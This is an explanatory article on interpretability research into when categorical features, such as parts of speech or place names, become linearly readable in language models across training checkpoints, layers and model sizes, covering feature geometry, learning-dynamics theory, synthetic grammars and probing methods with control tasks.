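# How interpretable categorical features emerge across training checkpoints, layers and model sizes in large language models

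## What it means for a category to be readable inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training on a large body of text sets the lists of numbers it works with, and nobody writes grammar or geography into it by hand. Yet researchers who examine these numbers find that the program sorts words and passages into recognizable classes, such as plural nouns, place names or legal text. Research on the emergence of categorical features examines when in training, at which depth and at what model size a simple test can first pick out such a class. It is a branch of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

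### From text to numbers and back

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. Each layer computes a result from the token's vector and information from earlier tokens, then adds that result to the vector. Nearly all current language models use this design, called the transformer. The running total for each token is its residual stream, and the values at a given layer are that layer's activations. In Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, each token's vector has 2,048 numbers.

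After the last layer the model has to turn a vector into a prediction. It holds a fixed vector for every token that it could output, the token's unembedding, and takes the dot product of the two: it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. In symbols,

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where λ(x) is the final activation for the text x, γ(y) is the unembedding of token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A larger dot product means a more probable token.

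Training compares these probabilities with real text. The next-token loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the average loss. The weights, or parameters, are the model's adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step.

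### A direction and a threshold

A categorical concept, or category, is a property that sorts inputs into classes. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations, usually a direction, that responds to an identifiable property of the input. Researchers try to match features in the model to categories in the text.

Suppose a toy model keeps only two numbers per token. "Paris" is at (3, 1), "Kenya" at (4, 2) and "Osaka" at (1, 0), while "table" is at (1, 2), "green" at (2, 4) and "run" at (0, 1). Neither number alone separates the places from the other words, because "green" has a higher first number than "Osaka", and "Kenya" has the same second number as "table". Subtracting the second number from the first gives the places scores of 2, 2 and 1 and the other words scores of −1, −2 and −1, so a cutoff at zero separates them. The weights (1, −1) define a direction in the plane, the score measures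 how far a word lies along that direction, and the cutoff is a line perpendicular to it. If new words also fall on the correct side, such as "Berlin" at (3, 2), the category "place name" is linearly readable in this model. Researchers call a classifier that fits such weights to labeled examples a linear probe.

The condition about new words matters more as vectors get longer. In a space of d dimensions, a flat cut can split almost any d + 1 points into any two groups. With 2,048 numbers per token, a perfect score on 2,000 words that were used to choose the weights is therefore no evidence that the category is readable.

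Linear readability also requires more than the presence of information. If the activations for place names lay in a small disc and those for all other words lay in a ring around it, the activations would fully determine whether a word was a place name, but no straight line could separate the two groups.

### More features than dimensions

Language has far more properties worth tracking than a model's activation for each token has dimensions. The usual explanation of how they fit is superposition, in which the model stores many more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write this hypothesis as x(t) = Σ fᵢ(t)vᵢ, where the activation x for an input t is a sum of feature directions vᵢ, each multiplied by its current strength fᵢ. Most strengths are zero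 for any given input, and the dot product of any two directions stays below some small bound.

This is easy in a high-dimensional space because two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions.

Reading a feature along its direction gives the feature's strength plus a little interference from every other active feature. If the directions are random, ten other features of strength 1 add noise of about 0.07, which is small enough for a threshold of 0.5 to work well. A thousand would add about 0.7 and hide the signal. In a model with only 128 numbers per token, ten features already add 0.28. A trained model can arrange its directions better than chance, but a narrow model has less room to do so, and a category may be harder to read there for that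 reason alone.

### Categories as corners, hierarchies as right angles

A direction is enough to represent a contrast between two poles. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen". But many categories, such as "animal", have no opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out a geometry for these in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

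A vector represents "animal" if adding it to the model's final activation makes animal words more probable without changing the relative odds of other attributes, such as mammal against bird or English against French. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "I have a" as an example in a conference talk. Adding a vector ℓ changes the log-odds of "dog" against "tiger" by ℓ·(γ(dog) − γ(tiger)), where γ(w) is the model's output vector for the word w. This change must be zero, so both words need the same dot product with ℓ, as does every other animal word. All non-animal words must also share a single value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The value shared by the animal words then gives ℓ a natural length as well as a direction, so it can be added and subtracted as a vector.

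A category with several members, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, is then represented by the shape whose corners are the members' vectors. Park and colleagues prove that for what they call natural categories, this shape is a simplex (a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and so on), so no member's vector is a blend of the others.

Hierarchical relations between categories correspond to right angles between vectors. If adding "animal" must not change the odds of mammal against bird, the animal vector has to be orthogonal to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. In a three-dimensional example, let animal be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0) and bird (2, 0, 1). The difference between bird and mammal is (0, −1, 1), and its dot product with the animal vector is zero. The step from animal to mammal, (0, 1, 0), is also orthogonal to animal. But the mammal and bird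 vectors are far from orthogonal to each other, with a cosine of 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), because each contains the whole animal vector. A method that looks for separate directions for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" therefore has to distinguish three vectors that point in similar directions.

Angles depend on how the space is scaled. Park and colleagues first rescale the unembeddings so that they spread equally in all directions, which statisticians call whitening, and the right angles hold in this rescaled space.

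### What the tests found

The main experiments used the unembeddings of Gemma-2B and took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Park and colleagues kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. In theory, members should land at 1 and other words at 0. For the nouns, held-out members landed near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words, held-out members also fell to about 0.

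Park and colleagues also added vectors to the model's final activation. Adding a vector that points from plant toward animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average and changed those of reptile words against mammal words by −0.06. However, the standard deviation across individual reptile–mammal pairs was 1.2, and a shift of that size multiplies a pair's odds by more than three. The theory holds for the category as a whole but only loosely for individual words, which is roughly what Park and colleagues expect of an imperfectly trained network.

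The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, on the forum LessWrong, challenges the right-angle and simplex results by running the original code on other word lists. Words for joy came out unrelated to sadness, though one would expect them to be opposites. Categories of random objects also formed simplices, as did animal categories in an untrained unembedding table of random numbers. The post attributes this to whitening, which pushes vectors toward right angles, and to the use of 2,048 dimensions, where a random vector almost never falls inside a shape spanned by a few others.

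Park replied that the hierarchy result passes a control that random geometry fails. In WordNet, every mammal word is also an animal word, and this overlap alone can produce right angles between the estimated vectors. The team therefore estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the words, which breaks the overlap. With shuffled unembeddings, the vectors were then no longer orthogonal, with cosines around −0.2, while with the real unembeddings the cosines stayed close to 0.

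That answer at least partly supports the finding of right angles between parents and children. It does little to support the simplices, because distinct corners are easy to get in a space with so many dimensions. The projection of held-out words is the simplest result and also the strongest, because a shuffled table fails that test completely. Whatever its cause, the arrangement is not unique to large models. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, also found a hierarchical layout in word2vec, a much older method of making word vectors.

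The whitening method works only for the final layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, and only for single-token words. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the intermediate layers of four models, using chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia. Many of these chains included names several tokens long. For each level of a hierarchy, they estimated a linear map between the activations of children and parents, then tested it on branches not used to estimate it. For instance, maps estimated on Europe, the Americas and Oceania were tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps picked the correct parent for 52% of research topics and 93% of organizations, with locations, persons and organisms in between. Sakata and colleagues kept only facts that the model had got right in an earlier quiz, so the scores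 measure how readable the model's knowledge is, not how much it knows.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Park's scheme gives each attribute a single direction. Engels and colleagues object that a single direction cannot represent some features. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A simplex with one corner per breed is therefore not truly multi-dimensional, and the objection does not apply to most ordinary categories.

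A category can be readable when its members are arranged in a circle. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into candidate features without labels, Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the complete activation from a problem about the other day. Mistral and Llama solved only 31 and 29 of the 49 problems, respectively. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved 8, and guessing would give 7. A model can evidently have a clear representation of a category that does not help it with the obvious task.

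Each weekday is linearly readable even though the days lie on a circle, because a straight cut can separate any one corner of a heptagon from the rest. No single direction captures the cyclic order of the days, however. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether anything lies between the corners. In Llama 3.1 8B, mentioning a clock time moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute. The weekdays therefore behave like a category, with seven separate states arranged in a ring.

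The same experiments complicate the use of any fixed threshold. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighboring days. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23.

Activations for other words are less orderly. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into different prompts in 23 models and recorded how the activations moved. The main direction of movement accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance. A cut that works in one kind of sentence may therefore fail in another, so a claim that a category is readable is supported only for the kind of text used to test it.

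### The Pythia suite

Studying how a category becomes readable requires checkpoints from throughout training, but most developers release only the final weights, if any. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published the Pythia suite in 2023 to fill this gap. The suite contains transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and provides 154 public checkpoints for each model. These were saved at step 0, before any training, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens, for a total of about 300 billion over a full run.

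Most research on the emergence of categories uses Pythia because the models differ in little besides size. They are trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between two of them at a given step cannot come from the data. The smaller ones run on modest hardware. The checkpoint at step 0 is useful in the dispute over simplices because training cannot have produced a pattern that is already there.

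Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when the models read about a billion tokens. It is also old and small by the standards of 2026, and Hu and colleagues include it only as an older-generation reference. It is unclear how far findings from Pythia carry over to the strongest current models.

### Three senses of "emergence"

Emergence, in its basic sense, is a category's first appearance, at the earliest checkpoint, lowest layer or smallest model where a test can read it. It can be gradual, and where it occurs depends on the accuracy threshold chosen. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 60% at step 1,000, 68% at step 2,000, 76% at step 4,000 and 84% at step 8,000. The category emerges at step 2,000 if the threshold is 65%, and at step 4,000 if it is 75%.

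Other writers use the word only for a sudden jump from near chance to a high score over a short stretch of training. The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely they can measure the speed of that jump. Pythia, for example, has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so a category that became steadily more readable over those billion tokens would appear to jump at step 1,000.

Emergence can also mean that something appears only in models above a certain size. Suppose a category is readable at the end of training in the Pythia model with 410 million parameters but not in the one with 70 million. The smaller model may be too small to represent the category, or it may learn it more slowly and training ended too soon. We can't distinguish these explanations from the final checkpoints alone, but earlier checkpoints at least show whether the smaller model was still improving when training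 stopped.

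## Why predicting the next word produces categories, and in what order

Words from one category tend to fit the same gaps in a text. A model predicting the next word can therefore lower its loss on many words at once by treating "dog" and "cat" alike, while telling them apart lowers the loss less. This suggests that broad categories should become readable before fine distinctions. Mathematical work on simple networks makes this prediction precise and identifies the conditions under which it fails.

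### Learning times in a linear network

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives an exact solution for how a linear network with two layers of weights learns. The input x stands for an item, such as a canary, and the target output lists the item's properties, such as "can fly". The first weight matrix produces a hidden vector W₁x, and the second turns it into a prediction, W₂W₁x. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the target.

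The course of learning depends on the input-output correlation matrix, a table of how strongly each item is associated with each property. Singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simple patterns called modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among items, such as animals against plants, with a contrast among properties, such as moving against having roots. A mode's singular value s measures how much of the table that mode accounts for.

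Let a be the strength with which the network currently reproduces a mode. From small starting weights, a follows an S-shaped curve given by

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The factor a on the right comes from having two layers. Each layer can improve a mode only in proportion to what the other layer already passes on, so a weak mode grows slowly at first and then speeds up. A mode that starts at a small strength ε comes within ε of its final strength after a time of about

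t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

The logarithm changes little from mode to mode, so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Suppose a model sees two animals, "dog" and "cat", and two plants, "oak" and "rose", with one output for each word. The correlation is 1 between a word and its own output, 0.6 between a word and the other output in its category, and 0.2 between a word and each output in the other category. Multiplying this correlation matrix by the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which contrasts animals with plants, gives 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2 in the first row, so the category contrast has a singular value of 1.2. The same method gives the singular values of the other modes.

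| Mode | Pattern over dog, cat, oak, rose | Singular value | Learning time for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all words | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.0 | 3.8τ |
| Category | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.2 | 5.9τ |
| Single words | (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.4 each | 15.0τ |

The network learns the category about 2.5 times sooner than the single words, and the ratio approaches 3 as the starting weights are made smaller. At time 5τ, the category mode has reached 99% of its final strength while the single-word modes have reached only 12%, so the network treats "dog" and "cat" almost as the same word.

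In a network with a single layer of weights, by contrast, every mode approaches its final strength as 1 − e^(−t/τ), whatever its singular value, so all modes reach 99% by time 5τ. The predicted order therefore requires depth as well as the right data statistics. Depth also produces the S-shaped learning curve. With very small starting weights, a mode stays close to zero for nearly all its learning time and then rises quickly, so a category can seem to appear suddenly between two checkpoints even though the data and the learning rule haven't changed.

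Because a network learns some modes later than others, it makes temporary errors. Saxe and colleagues tracked how strongly a network predicted that a salmon can fly. The prediction grew stronger while the network had learned only that a salmon is an animal, then weakened once the network had separated birds from fish. Some measurements of a model may therefore get worse during training before they get better.

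### When the broad category does not come first

Saxe and colleagues also generated data by passing properties down a family tree, with a small chance of change along each branch. Broader splits always had larger singular values in these data, so the network learned them first. Other data can reverse the order. In the four-word example, if the correlation is p within a category and q across categories, the category mode has a singular value of 1 + p − 2q and the single-word modes each have a singular value of 1 − p. The network learns the single-word modes first whenever q is larger than p. With p = 0 and q = 0.2, the singular values are 0.6 for the category mode and 1.0 for the single-word modes.

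Some categories are too weak to learn at all. Suppose a category consists of K₁ items that often share K₂ properties, in a noisy collection of N₁ items and N₂ properties. For this case, Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = SNR × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, grows with the gap between how often the properties occur inside the category and outside it. The network fails to learn the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items with 40 shared properties has a coherence of 1.26 and passes. One with 30 of each has 0.71 and does not.

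These results assume squared error, small starting weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a language model, so it is unclear how much of the theory applies.

### From properties to next words

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) apply the argument to text. They define a table with a row for every word in the vocabulary and a column for every context in the training data. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise, and they then subtract each column's average. Words that follow the same contexts have similar rows. In their analysis, a language model's word and context vectors come to reflect the table's modes, even though the model never builds the table.

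The analysis replaces the transformer with a simplified model that can assign any vector to each context. Each context then acts as a separate input, so the inputs are uncorrelated, as required. Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove that, for squared error, a mode with singular value σ appears at a time proportional to 1/σ. They don't prove this for the next-token loss that language models use, but in their simulations the modes with the largest singular values still grew first.

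They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By epoch 20 (the 20th pass through the training data), the model could tell contexts that fit any animal from those that fit any plant. Between epochs 40 and 200, it learned narrower classes, such as organisms that live in water.

In more natural text, a single mode seldom matches a category. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built tables with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from simple stories and from Wikipedia, and found that combinations of modes were easier to interpret than single modes. In the stories, the combined signs of the first two modes picked out verbs, the third mode separated past from present tense, and the fifth helped separate "-ing" forms. A category that depends on several modes may therefore not be fully readable until the slowest of them has grown.

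Word frequency also changes the order. Suppose half the classes in a data set are common, and each has R times as many examples as a rare class. The singular value is then √R for distinctions among common classes, √((R + 1)/2) for the split between common and rare classes, and 1 for distinctions among rare classes. For R = 10 these are 3.2, 2.3 and 1, so the network should tell common classes apart before it separates common from rare. An image classifier trained on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each followed this order. By step 13 it recognized the two common digits but still misclassified the rare ones, and at step 55 the only digits it confused with each other were the two rare ones. In the simplified model, giving common examples less weight made all the singular values equal, and the modes then appeared together.

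The proofs behind this theory assume that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, but real models have far fewer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect a model with fewer dimensions to keep only the strongest modes, as happened in a small simulation with three dimensions.

Nava and Wyart provide some evidence that English has the statistics needed for a broad-first order. They measured how much more often than chance two words occur near each other, on a scale where 0 means chance. This excess fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted curve gives 0.57 for a word and its parent, 0.17 for two siblings and 0.01 for words four steps apart. They prove that, in a regular tree, if the excess is positive and falls with distance, the modes for broad splits rank ahead of those for the finer splits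 below them. The modes of word2vec vectors and of Gemma's unembeddings were arranged similarly. Because these models were already trained, the result establishes the ranking that the theory requires but does not test the order of learning.

### Synthetic grammars

Researchers can test that order by inventing a language whose categories they know. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) used a grammar in which every string contains one word from each of four classes, M, N, P and Q. Each class has 40 words. P and Q each divide into two middle classes of 20 words and four local classes of 10. A word from one local class of P can precede only words from the matching local class of Q. The four permitted patterns yield 320,000 strings, and the team used 95% of them for training.

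The models were tiny transformers with one layer and four numbers per token. In one run of 150,000 steps, Wang and colleagues looked at two-dimensional maps of the word vectors and saw the global classes separate by step 24,000, the middle classes by step 69,000 and the local classes by step 134,000. They then trained 100 more models and measured how much probability each assigned to the correct global, middle and local class when predicting the last word. On average, this probability became high first for the global class and last for the local class. The order held in six versions of the grammar with the classes rearranged.

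Part of this second result follows from the measure itself, because every word in a local class is also in the global class, so the probability of the global class can never be lower. The gap between the two probabilities can still indicate which class the model learned first. A model that has learned only the global class should give it a probability near 1 and the correct local class about 0.25, whereas in a model that learned local classes first, the two would rise together. One model's predictions at step 15,000 support the view that the global class is learned first. Its 40 most probable words were exactly the 40 words of Q, but the local classes were mixed up among them. It ranked some combinations that never occur in the grammar above others that were in its training data.

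This is good evidence that a transformer can learn broad categories before finer ones when its data have neatly nested classes of equal size. However, the models had only four dimensions for about 170 words, which may have made the finer distinctions harder to learn.

Learning progressed differently on a second synthetic grammar. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained a model on documents generated from nested rules for sections, sentences, subjects, verbs and objects. By about step 4,000, the model put nearly all its probability on words that the grammar allowed next. The tree structure of sentences became readable later, using a linear map fitted to make distances between word vectors match the number of steps between words in the sentence's parse tree. In layers 5 to 10, this method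 eventually recovered about 90% of the links in the tree.

So the model learned which words can come next before it represented how the whole sentence fits together. This does not contradict Wang's result, because a broad word class can still be easy to use locally. Wang's study measures how broad the categories are, while the other measures how deep the sentence structure is, and a model can progress on both.

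### Categories that appear early and then weaken

The co-occurrence account has a problem with long contexts. Two words get similar rows in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's table because they follow some of the same contexts, but a passage of several hundred words is almost always unique and has only one recorded next word. If every context has a single next word and all next words are equally common, the table no longer shows that any two of them are related. Work on neural collapse predicts that after long training on such data, a classifier's representations of all examples with the same label, here the next word, converge to one point. The points for different labels become equally far apart, so the distances between them don't show which words belong to the same category.

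*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this with three synthetic languages. In the simplest, each input consists of a unique number, a color word and a shape word, such as "768, dark red, small circle", and the label is "red circle". Two colors and four shapes make eight labels, and there are 800 examples. The labels do not indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

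Zhao and colleagues compared the similarity of the model's final vectors for every pair of examples with two predictions, one based on how many attributes the pair shared and the other only on whether their labels matched. Around epoch 30, the similarities closely followed the shared attributes, with correlations close to 1 for some models. By epoch 10,000, this structure had weakened and the similarities had moved toward the label-only pattern. The same rise and fall occurred in a language with subjects, verbs and objects and in one with nested brackets, although the narrowest models kept more of the category structure in the bracket language.

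The effect does not require depth or attention. It also appeared in a much simpler model, which adds up the vectors of the input words and rescales the sum to length 1. For that model, Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain starting conditions, the first training step pushes the vectors toward the shared attributes, and that any perfect final solution has the label-only pattern. Red circles and red squares share input words, so training on one also changes the vectors of the other. Categories can therefore arise from overlap among inputs even when the outputs do not overlap. Without the rescaling, the simple model kept its categories to the end of training.

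Categories may not fade in large language models, which are trained differently from the synthetic models. The synthetic models were trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas a language model is typically trained on most of its text about once. The synthetic models also made only one prediction per example, while a language model predicts a word at every position, including the first few, where the same short context recurs with different continuations.

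A probe might also miss the change. With eight equally distant points, a linear boundary can separate any group from the rest, so a classifier for "red" could still score perfectly on all eight labels. It would fail only when tested on labels left out of its training, such as "red star" and "blue star". A test of whether a category has survived therefore needs held-out labels as well as held-out examples.

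### Words first or categories first

Some studies of real checkpoints report the opposite order, with features for particular words appearing before features for abstract categories. Researchers have long proposed a similar order for how children learn language. Wang and colleagues describe an account in which a child first learns that the one kicking is named before "kick" and the one kicked after it, then notices that other action verbs work the same way, and only later forms a general pattern. They designed their experiment to test whether learning follows this path or starts with broad categories. But the smallest classes in their grammar contain ten interchangeable words, so the experiment doesn't test features for single words.

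A transformer assigns every token its own random vector before training starts. These vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a linear test can pick out the token "dog" at step 0. But a test fitted to some animal words cannot pick out others, because their random vectors have nothing in common. A word-specific feature at an early checkpoint may therefore reflect which token the model received, while the singular-value theory describes what training adds.

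A category can also be called "abstract" either because it is broad or because recognizing it requires more context. "Noun" is a broad category, but a model can recognize many nouns from the token alone. "Legal text" may cover fewer tokens, but recognizing it requires information from a whole passage. If features for legal text appear late, the model may have needed time to learn how to combine words, so the delay is weak evidence about whether models learn broad categories before narrow ones.

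Word frequency is another confound, because the theory predicts that a model can learn distinctions among common words before a broad split that involves rare ones. A test that distinguishes the two orders would have to compare levels of one hierarchy, such as animal, bird and "robin", at the same checkpoints and with similar frequencies. It would also have to measure what the model predicts after each word, because the word's identity is readable from the start.

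### Why the categories should be linear

One argument for why a weighted sum should be enough to read a category starts from the training objective. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden concepts, each with a fixed set of possible values, generate both the context and the next token. Once the concepts are known, the context provides no further information about that token.

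A simple case shows why this leads to linearity. Suppose the only concept is the language of the text, and that "chien" occurs only in French and "dog" only in English. The ratio of their probabilities after a context x then equals the ratio of the probabilities of French and English, times a constant. In a language model, the logarithm of the first ratio is

log [P(chien | x) / P(dog | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(chien) − γ(dog)),

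where λ(x) is the final activation and γ gives the output vectors. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the activation. If the model predicts correctly, this sum therefore gives the log-odds that the text is French, up to a constant, and a threshold turns it into a linear classifier.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general version in which the final activation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of all combinations of concepts. They assume the model has learned the true next-token probabilities, its output vectors are diverse enough to span the space, and the context and next token together almost determine the concepts. They also assume that the tokens used in the proof differ little in the concepts they suggest, a condition that strong cues such as "chien" are unlikely to meet.

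The empirical support is modest. In simulations, linear classifiers became more accurate as the observed data revealed more about the hidden concepts, as the theorem predicts. Liu and colleagues also tested 27 two-way contrasts in Pythia and Llama models, and each classifier aligned much more closely with the direction of its own contrast than with the others. But they fitted the classifiers to the same word pairs that defined the directions, so some alignment was expected. For research on checkpoints, the most important assumption is that the model predicts correctly, because a model early in training is far from doing so.

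The second argument is based on the transformer's architecture. Some parts of a transformer apply only weighted sums to the residual stream, including the final output layer and the step in which attention copies information between tokens. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves that a feature passed on through such a part must occupy the same directions in every context. But the paper's definition of such a feature already requires that a weighted sum can recover it. The theorem therefore explains why one direction works across contexts, but it cannot show that a particular category is linear.

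Their tests of shared directions are more informative. They used the activation for a class name, such as "France", to classify descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head reached 83% on five countries and 84% on six classes of animals, without any training on labeled descriptions. In the much smaller GPT-2, the best head reached 38% and 25%, compared with 20% and 17% for guessing. Both models' scores are somewhat inflated because they come from only the best head.

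Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, replacing its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model answered about 95% of problems correctly, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations was correct only about 20% of the time. The probe succeeded in other runs, where the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern. A network can therefore hold and use information that a linear probe misses. The middle layers of a language model also feed into nonlinear steps, so the model could use a category there before a linear probe can detect it, or even if a linear probe never can.

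## Testing with a linear probe when a category becomes readable

To find when a category becomes readable, researchers fit a new linear probe at every saved checkpoint and look for the point where the score rises. But a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned, so most steps in the procedure are meant to rule those reasons out.

### The procedure

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 properties of words through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M (24 layers) and Pythia-1B (16 layers). (This is a different team from the one behind the synthetic grammar with four word classes.) For part of speech, they used the following procedure.

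1. Choose the labels. Wang and colleagues used a public collection of English web text with 16 part-of-speech tags. They kept only tags with at least 100 training words and 10 test words, because the score for a rarer tag would depend heavily on luck.
2. Record the activations. The model processes every sentence with its weights frozen, and the researchers save each word's activation at each layer. They use the same sentences at every checkpoint, so a change in the score cannot come from the text.
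3. Center the activations by subtracting their average over the training set. Transformer activations share a large common component, and a probe could otherwise spend part of its weights on fitting it.
4. Fit a softmax probe, p(y | h) = softmax(W(h − h̄) + b). Here h is the activation, h̄ is the average, W has one row of weights for each tag, b is a constant for each tag, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Keeping the probe linear limits how much it can work out for itself.
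5. Score the probe on held-out sentences. This guards against a probe that has merely fitted its training examples.
6. Fit a control probe to random labels. Each distinct word, or word type, gets one random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. If "table" draws "verb", every "table" in the training and test sentences counts as a verb. A probe can succeed at this only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their tags.
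7. Subtract the control score from the real score. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Leaving out the centering changed little for most properties in Pythia-410M. Centering the target values mattered more for the study's five numerical properties, such as the logarithm of a word's frequency. These values average −6.93, and the constant term could move only about 1.5 during the probe's training. When Wang and colleagues did not center the target values, the typical R² fell from 0.83 to −2.99. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.) The model was the same in both cases, and the predictions still tracked the true values almost as closely as before.

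### What the control catches, and what it misses

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed for 45 part-of-speech tags in ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers, an older design than the transformer.

| Probe | Input to the probe | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
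| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer is no better at real tags than the linear one, but it can memorize nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The last row matters most for determining when a category becomes readable. Probing recurrent layers with random weights, fed with ELMo's word vectors, gives 96.3% accuracy. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about part of speech, but its selectivity differs from that of the random layers by nearly 11 points.

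Probes can also score high on newer models before training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. One task was to identify the indirect object in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The probe scored 92.8% at initialization. Without a score from step 0, researchers could easily mistake this for very early learning.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that selectivity penalizes memorization, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They also argue for always using the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information about grammar the activations contain. But they prove that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much of this information as the sentence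 itself, which makes the quantity uninformative.

The same argument applies to checkpoints. An untrained transformer also turns different sentences into different activations, so a perfect probe would score the same at step 0 as at the end of training. Training must instead change how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues agree that this ease is worth measuring but say that nobody has defined it well. A linear probe provides only a crude definition, but for this purpose it is better than an unrestricted probe.

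The control also does not remove real regularities between words and labels. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can do well without information about context. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words, with fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector. BERT's activations yielded more information about part of speech than fastText's vectors in only five of eleven languages. In English the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. So when part of speech becomes readable during training, the model may have changed mostly in how it represents individual words and only slightly in how it uses their context.

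Selectivity can also change because control accuracy changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially on a random model, whereas in Hewitt and Liang's experiment it was higher for the untrained network than for ELMo. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), probes for a word's dictionary form were more accurate at early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, than at the end of training. Selectivity still rose throughout training, so control accuracy must have fallen even faster than probe accuracy. Probe accuracy and selectivity can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a category became more readable, so a study should report both.

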